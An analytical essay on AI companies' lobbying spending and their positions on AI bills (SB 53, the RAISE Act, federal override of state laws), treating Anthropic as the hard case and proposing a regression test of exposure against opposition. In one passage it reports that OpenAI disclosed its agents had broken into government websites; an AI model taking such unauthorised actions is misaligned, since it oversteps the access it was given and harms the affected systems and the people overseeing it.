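Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The table shows what six companies spent on federal lobbying for all purposes. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of official disclosures by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2026 figures are the sum of first-quarter spending from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*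 and second-quarter spending from its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit based on Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
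| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Under $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

Total lobbying spending in the table contradicts the claim, because the two companies that depend most on frontier AI spent the least in 2025. But Meta is much bigger than OpenAI and has many other reasons to lobby. Dividing spending by 2025 revenue reverses their ranking, with OpenAI at about $229 per million dollars and Meta at about $131.

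Changes over time are more informative. Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025, the year the government restricted the H20. But the increase began before the H20 order, which came in April. Issue One reports that Nvidia's $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 was 37% more than a year earlier, so it must have spent about $950,000 in the first quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. That early increase was probably a response to the broader export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

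The totals also miss much of what Nvidia did, because a chief executive's conversations with a president add very little to lobbying spending. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with President Trump. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned in November 2026. Some investors may have worried about losing access to the White House, though the company had also just lost its founder.

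Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly $1.6 million a year later. Over roughly the same period, its valuation rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion to $380 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent almost $2 million, a company record, on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The order against its models came less than three weeks before that quarter ended, so most of the spending probably had other causes, such as the Pentagon dispute.

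Spending kept rising in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so POGO's total can't be added directly to the table. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

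Election spending is far larger. According to Issue One, technology executives and companies had put more than $190 million into super PACs by the spring of 2026. These are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. In 2025, Issue One reported that Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs of its own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

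Most of the known money comes from people and companies that want lighter rules or a federal override of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's donation, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

### What the companies supported and opposed

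Companies' policy positions are better evidence of opposition than their spending. Developers can voluntarily sign the code of practice in the table to show how they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The column on federal override draws partly on Tech Oversight, a campaign group hostile to the largest technology companies. The group says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft want Congress to block state AI laws altogether.

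| Company | Dependence on frontier models | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice, 2025 | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Medium: Gemini supports its main products, but advertising brings in most revenue | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Signed | Supports it |
| Microsoft | Medium: sells its own and others' models through Azure | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Signed | Supports it, according to Tech Oversight |
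| Meta | Lower: sells almost only advertising | Lobbied against it | Did not endorse it | Refused to sign | Supports it |
| Nvidia | Indirect, through customers' demand for chips | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Not among the first signatories | Its chief executive has criticised state-by-state rules |
| OpenAI | High | Lobbied against it | Supported the weakened final version | Signed | Supports it |
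| Anthropic | High | Endorsed it | Supported the weakened final version | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; drafted a partial override in 2026 |

Of the companies in the table other than the chip maker Nvidia, Meta depends least on selling models, but it has resisted the rules most. If exposure to AI law explained its conduct, the exposure would have to come from something other than model sales, perhaps from its open-weight models, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them. Because an analyst could always find such a reason after seeing how a company behaved, researchers should measure exposure before examining conduct.

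OpenAI and Anthropic make a better comparison because they sell similar products and face most of the same rules. They took different sides on SB 53. OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they already followed similar federal or EU rules, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. Exposure can't easily explain that difference, though the law costs each company so little that neither had much financial reason to care.

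Comparing one company's positions on several bills gives the claim more support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that could have made developers liable for serious harm. OpenAI objected less strongly to the lighter SB 53, and it supported New York's law after the state had cut the penalties and duties. Its opposition shrank as the likely cost fell. However, the later laws may simply have been better written, and public concern about AI had grown in the meantime.

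The companies with no stated position were not necessarily neutral, since trade groups can oppose a bill on behalf of members that would rather not do so publicly. The head of one such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, leads the industry's campaign for a federal override, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Google and Meta are members. The campaign has suffered defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut, and the Democrats' victory in the November elections upended Republican plans for an override, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

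Companies can also slow regulation without opposing any particular bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in making the evidence less clear, because lawmakers who feel unsure are likely to wait. It reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta. Those ties don't show that any company influenced the text, and people with no financial interest also want evidence before laws pass. But a count of public positions would miss any opposition that takes this form.

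### Anthropic is the hard case

Companies with more at stake don't always oppose regulation more. Anthropic sells little besides AI, owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and has already lost sales to a government order. Yet it endorsed SB 53, funded candidates who support safeguards, and said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models.

Anthropic risked little by endorsing SB 53. The law mostly requires the company to publish things it already published, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million. The endorsement is therefore almost no evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rule threatened a tenth of its value.

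The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a more demanding test. A six-week delay would cost about $20 billion at the listing price, by the formula for delayed cash flows. That estimate is probably too high, and the shares rose after the announcement. Anthropic had also priced its shares 12 days earlier, so the news could no longer reduce what it raised from the offering. But the founders still owned large stakes, which would have lost value if the share price had fallen.

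In September, while it was still preparing to list, Anthropic took more of a risk with its offering. Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events.

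So the two most exposed developers made the largest commitments to slow down, the opposite of what we would expect if companies with more at stake simply opposed regulation more. But slowing down voluntarily is different from supporting a law, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, and a pause may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to look careful, since it had just disclosed that its agents had broken into government websites.

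Anthropic's record also contains evidence for the claim. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it raised $30 billion that same month. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it no longer made sense to make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The research group GovAI largely accepted that reasoning. One would also expect that reasoning from a company with a lot of new investors, so either competition or financial interest could explain the change.

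In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a confidential draft of a federal law to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it. Under the draft, as described in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would override some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed 13 months earlier.

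The draft accepts outside evaluation, which burdens a developer little, and narrows the power to stop sales, which burdens it a lot. A company protecting its value would write this, but a company that sincerely thought the June order against its models was arbitrary and wanted a court involved would write roughly the same thing. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would change the override and reconsider the thresholds.

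Anthropic's conduct is therefore a clear exception, which is enough to refute the claim that exposure determines a company's position. Exposure may still push companies towards opposition. Anthropic, for example, may support more regulation than its competitors but less than it would if it had nothing at stake. Testing that would require knowing what regulation its founders would have asked for if they had never raised the money.

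### Other explanations

Sincere beliefs are the simplest explanation for Anthropic's position on regulation. Its founders warned about AI risks when the company was worth very little, so its present value can't have caused those warnings. Beliefs could also explain opposition, since a manager may sincerely think that SB 1047 would have slowed useful research and oppose it whether or not it threatened the share price. But people tend to be convinced by arguments that suit them, and managers themselves may not know whether their beliefs or their financial interests came first.

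A company might also support rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. This explanation doesn't fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act well, because they largely spare small developers. It fits export controls better. Anthropic asks the government to keep advanced chips out of China, which would weaken its Chinese competitors, but it may also believe, as it says, that the controls protect national security.

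Competition with China gives American companies a reason to oppose rules that slow only them. It should also lead them to favour limits on China's access to chips. Nvidia opposes such limits, arguing that they strengthen Chinese chip makers, while Anthropic cites the same rivalry to support the limits. Each position benefits the company's own sales, so financial interest predicts the companies' positions on this subject well.

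A company may want a federal override of state AI laws because it objects to the rules themselves, or only because it doesn't want to comply with 50 different sets of them. If inconsistency were its only objection, it would be content with a federal law as strict as California's. If it prefers to have state laws blocked with no federal law in their place, it objects to the rules. Members of Congress have proposed overrides with and without new federal duties, so the two motives can be distinguished by which proposals a company supports.

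Concern for its reputation can lead a company to support or oppose regulation. Anthropic's support for regulation may win it business customers, but it has also lost the company allies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners, and calls Anthropic the industry's most isolated leader. Reputation should affect what companies say in public more than what they say in private. The leaked draft was a rare chance to compare the two, and Anthropic's private proposal was more cautious about government power than its public image had suggested.

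A developer that wants to slow down could support regulation partly to reduce its legal risk under competition law. After Amodei's essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown. A law that required everyone to slow down would protect the companies from such suits much better than a voluntary agreement does.

### Why these six companies can't settle it

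Lobbying costs so little compared with these companies' values that even slight exposure to regulation would justify it. Suppose a rule would cost one company $27 billion and another only $270 million. Even for the second company, lowering the rule's probability by one percentage point is worth $2.7 million. Both companies have good reason to hire lobbyists, so a researcher can't tell just from seeing that both lobby which one has a hundred times as much at stake.

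We might be able to use lobbying spending to distinguish companies with more at stake from those with less if each company kept spending until another dollar was no longer worth it. But there are only so many members of Congress to meet, and a second team of lobbyists adds less than the first, so most of the differences in spending come from habit, company size and lobbying on unrelated bills.

Six companies are also too few for a regression. With six data points, the correlation between exposure and opposition has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.25 for 60 data points. The six aren't independent either, since some belong to the same trade groups and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. A researcher who wanted to control for size, business model and the founders' beliefs would have almost as many explanatory variables as companies.

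### A better test

A stronger study would compare many companies across many bills, and measure what each bill would cost each company before looking at what the company did about it. The equation could be:

oppositionᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × lossᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

Here lossᵢⱼ is the share of company i's value that bill j would destroy. The term aᵢ captures whatever makes a company support or oppose regulation in general, including its size and its founders' beliefs. The term bⱼ captures whatever makes a bill unpopular with everyone, such as bad drafting. With these accounted for, γ is positive if companies most strongly oppose the bills that would hurt them most. Anthropic's general sympathy for regulation would no longer count against the claim, because the study would compare its stance on bills that would cost it a lot with its stance on bills that would cost it little.

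Researchers could estimate the losses from abnormal stock returns on days when a bill's chances suddenly changed, and scale them using prediction-market odds, as in the study of the Waxman-Markey climate bill. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is a good candidate, because the ban had looked likely to survive days earlier. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, but most bills never advance, so only a few would produce usable price changes.

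Researchers could then check whether each company's lobbying reports for the next quarter listed the same bill. For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, they would need California and New York records, since federal reports don't cover state lobbying. They would have to use letters, testimony and comments to regulators to work out whether each company supported or opposed the bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses public comments to study how evidence reaches regulators, and such comments could also show what each company asked for.

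Large companies' share prices are a noisy measure of what a bill would cost them, and the noise would make γ look smaller than it is. If three-quarters of the variation in the measured losses were noise, the estimate from a simple regression would be only about a quarter of γ's true value. Including smaller companies, whose value depends more on a single rule, would reduce this bias.

Share prices also reflect the lobbying that investors expect. If investors are confident that Meta's lobbyists will win it an exemption, Meta's shares will barely fall when a bill advances. Meta would then appear in the study as a company that lobbies heavily with little at stake, although its stake looks small because investors expect the lobbying to work. Using only the first news about each bill, before anyone has had time to organise, would reduce the problem. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November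 2026 and OpenAI's don't trade yet, so such a study could include the two companies most important to the question only by using bills that Congress and the states have yet to consider.
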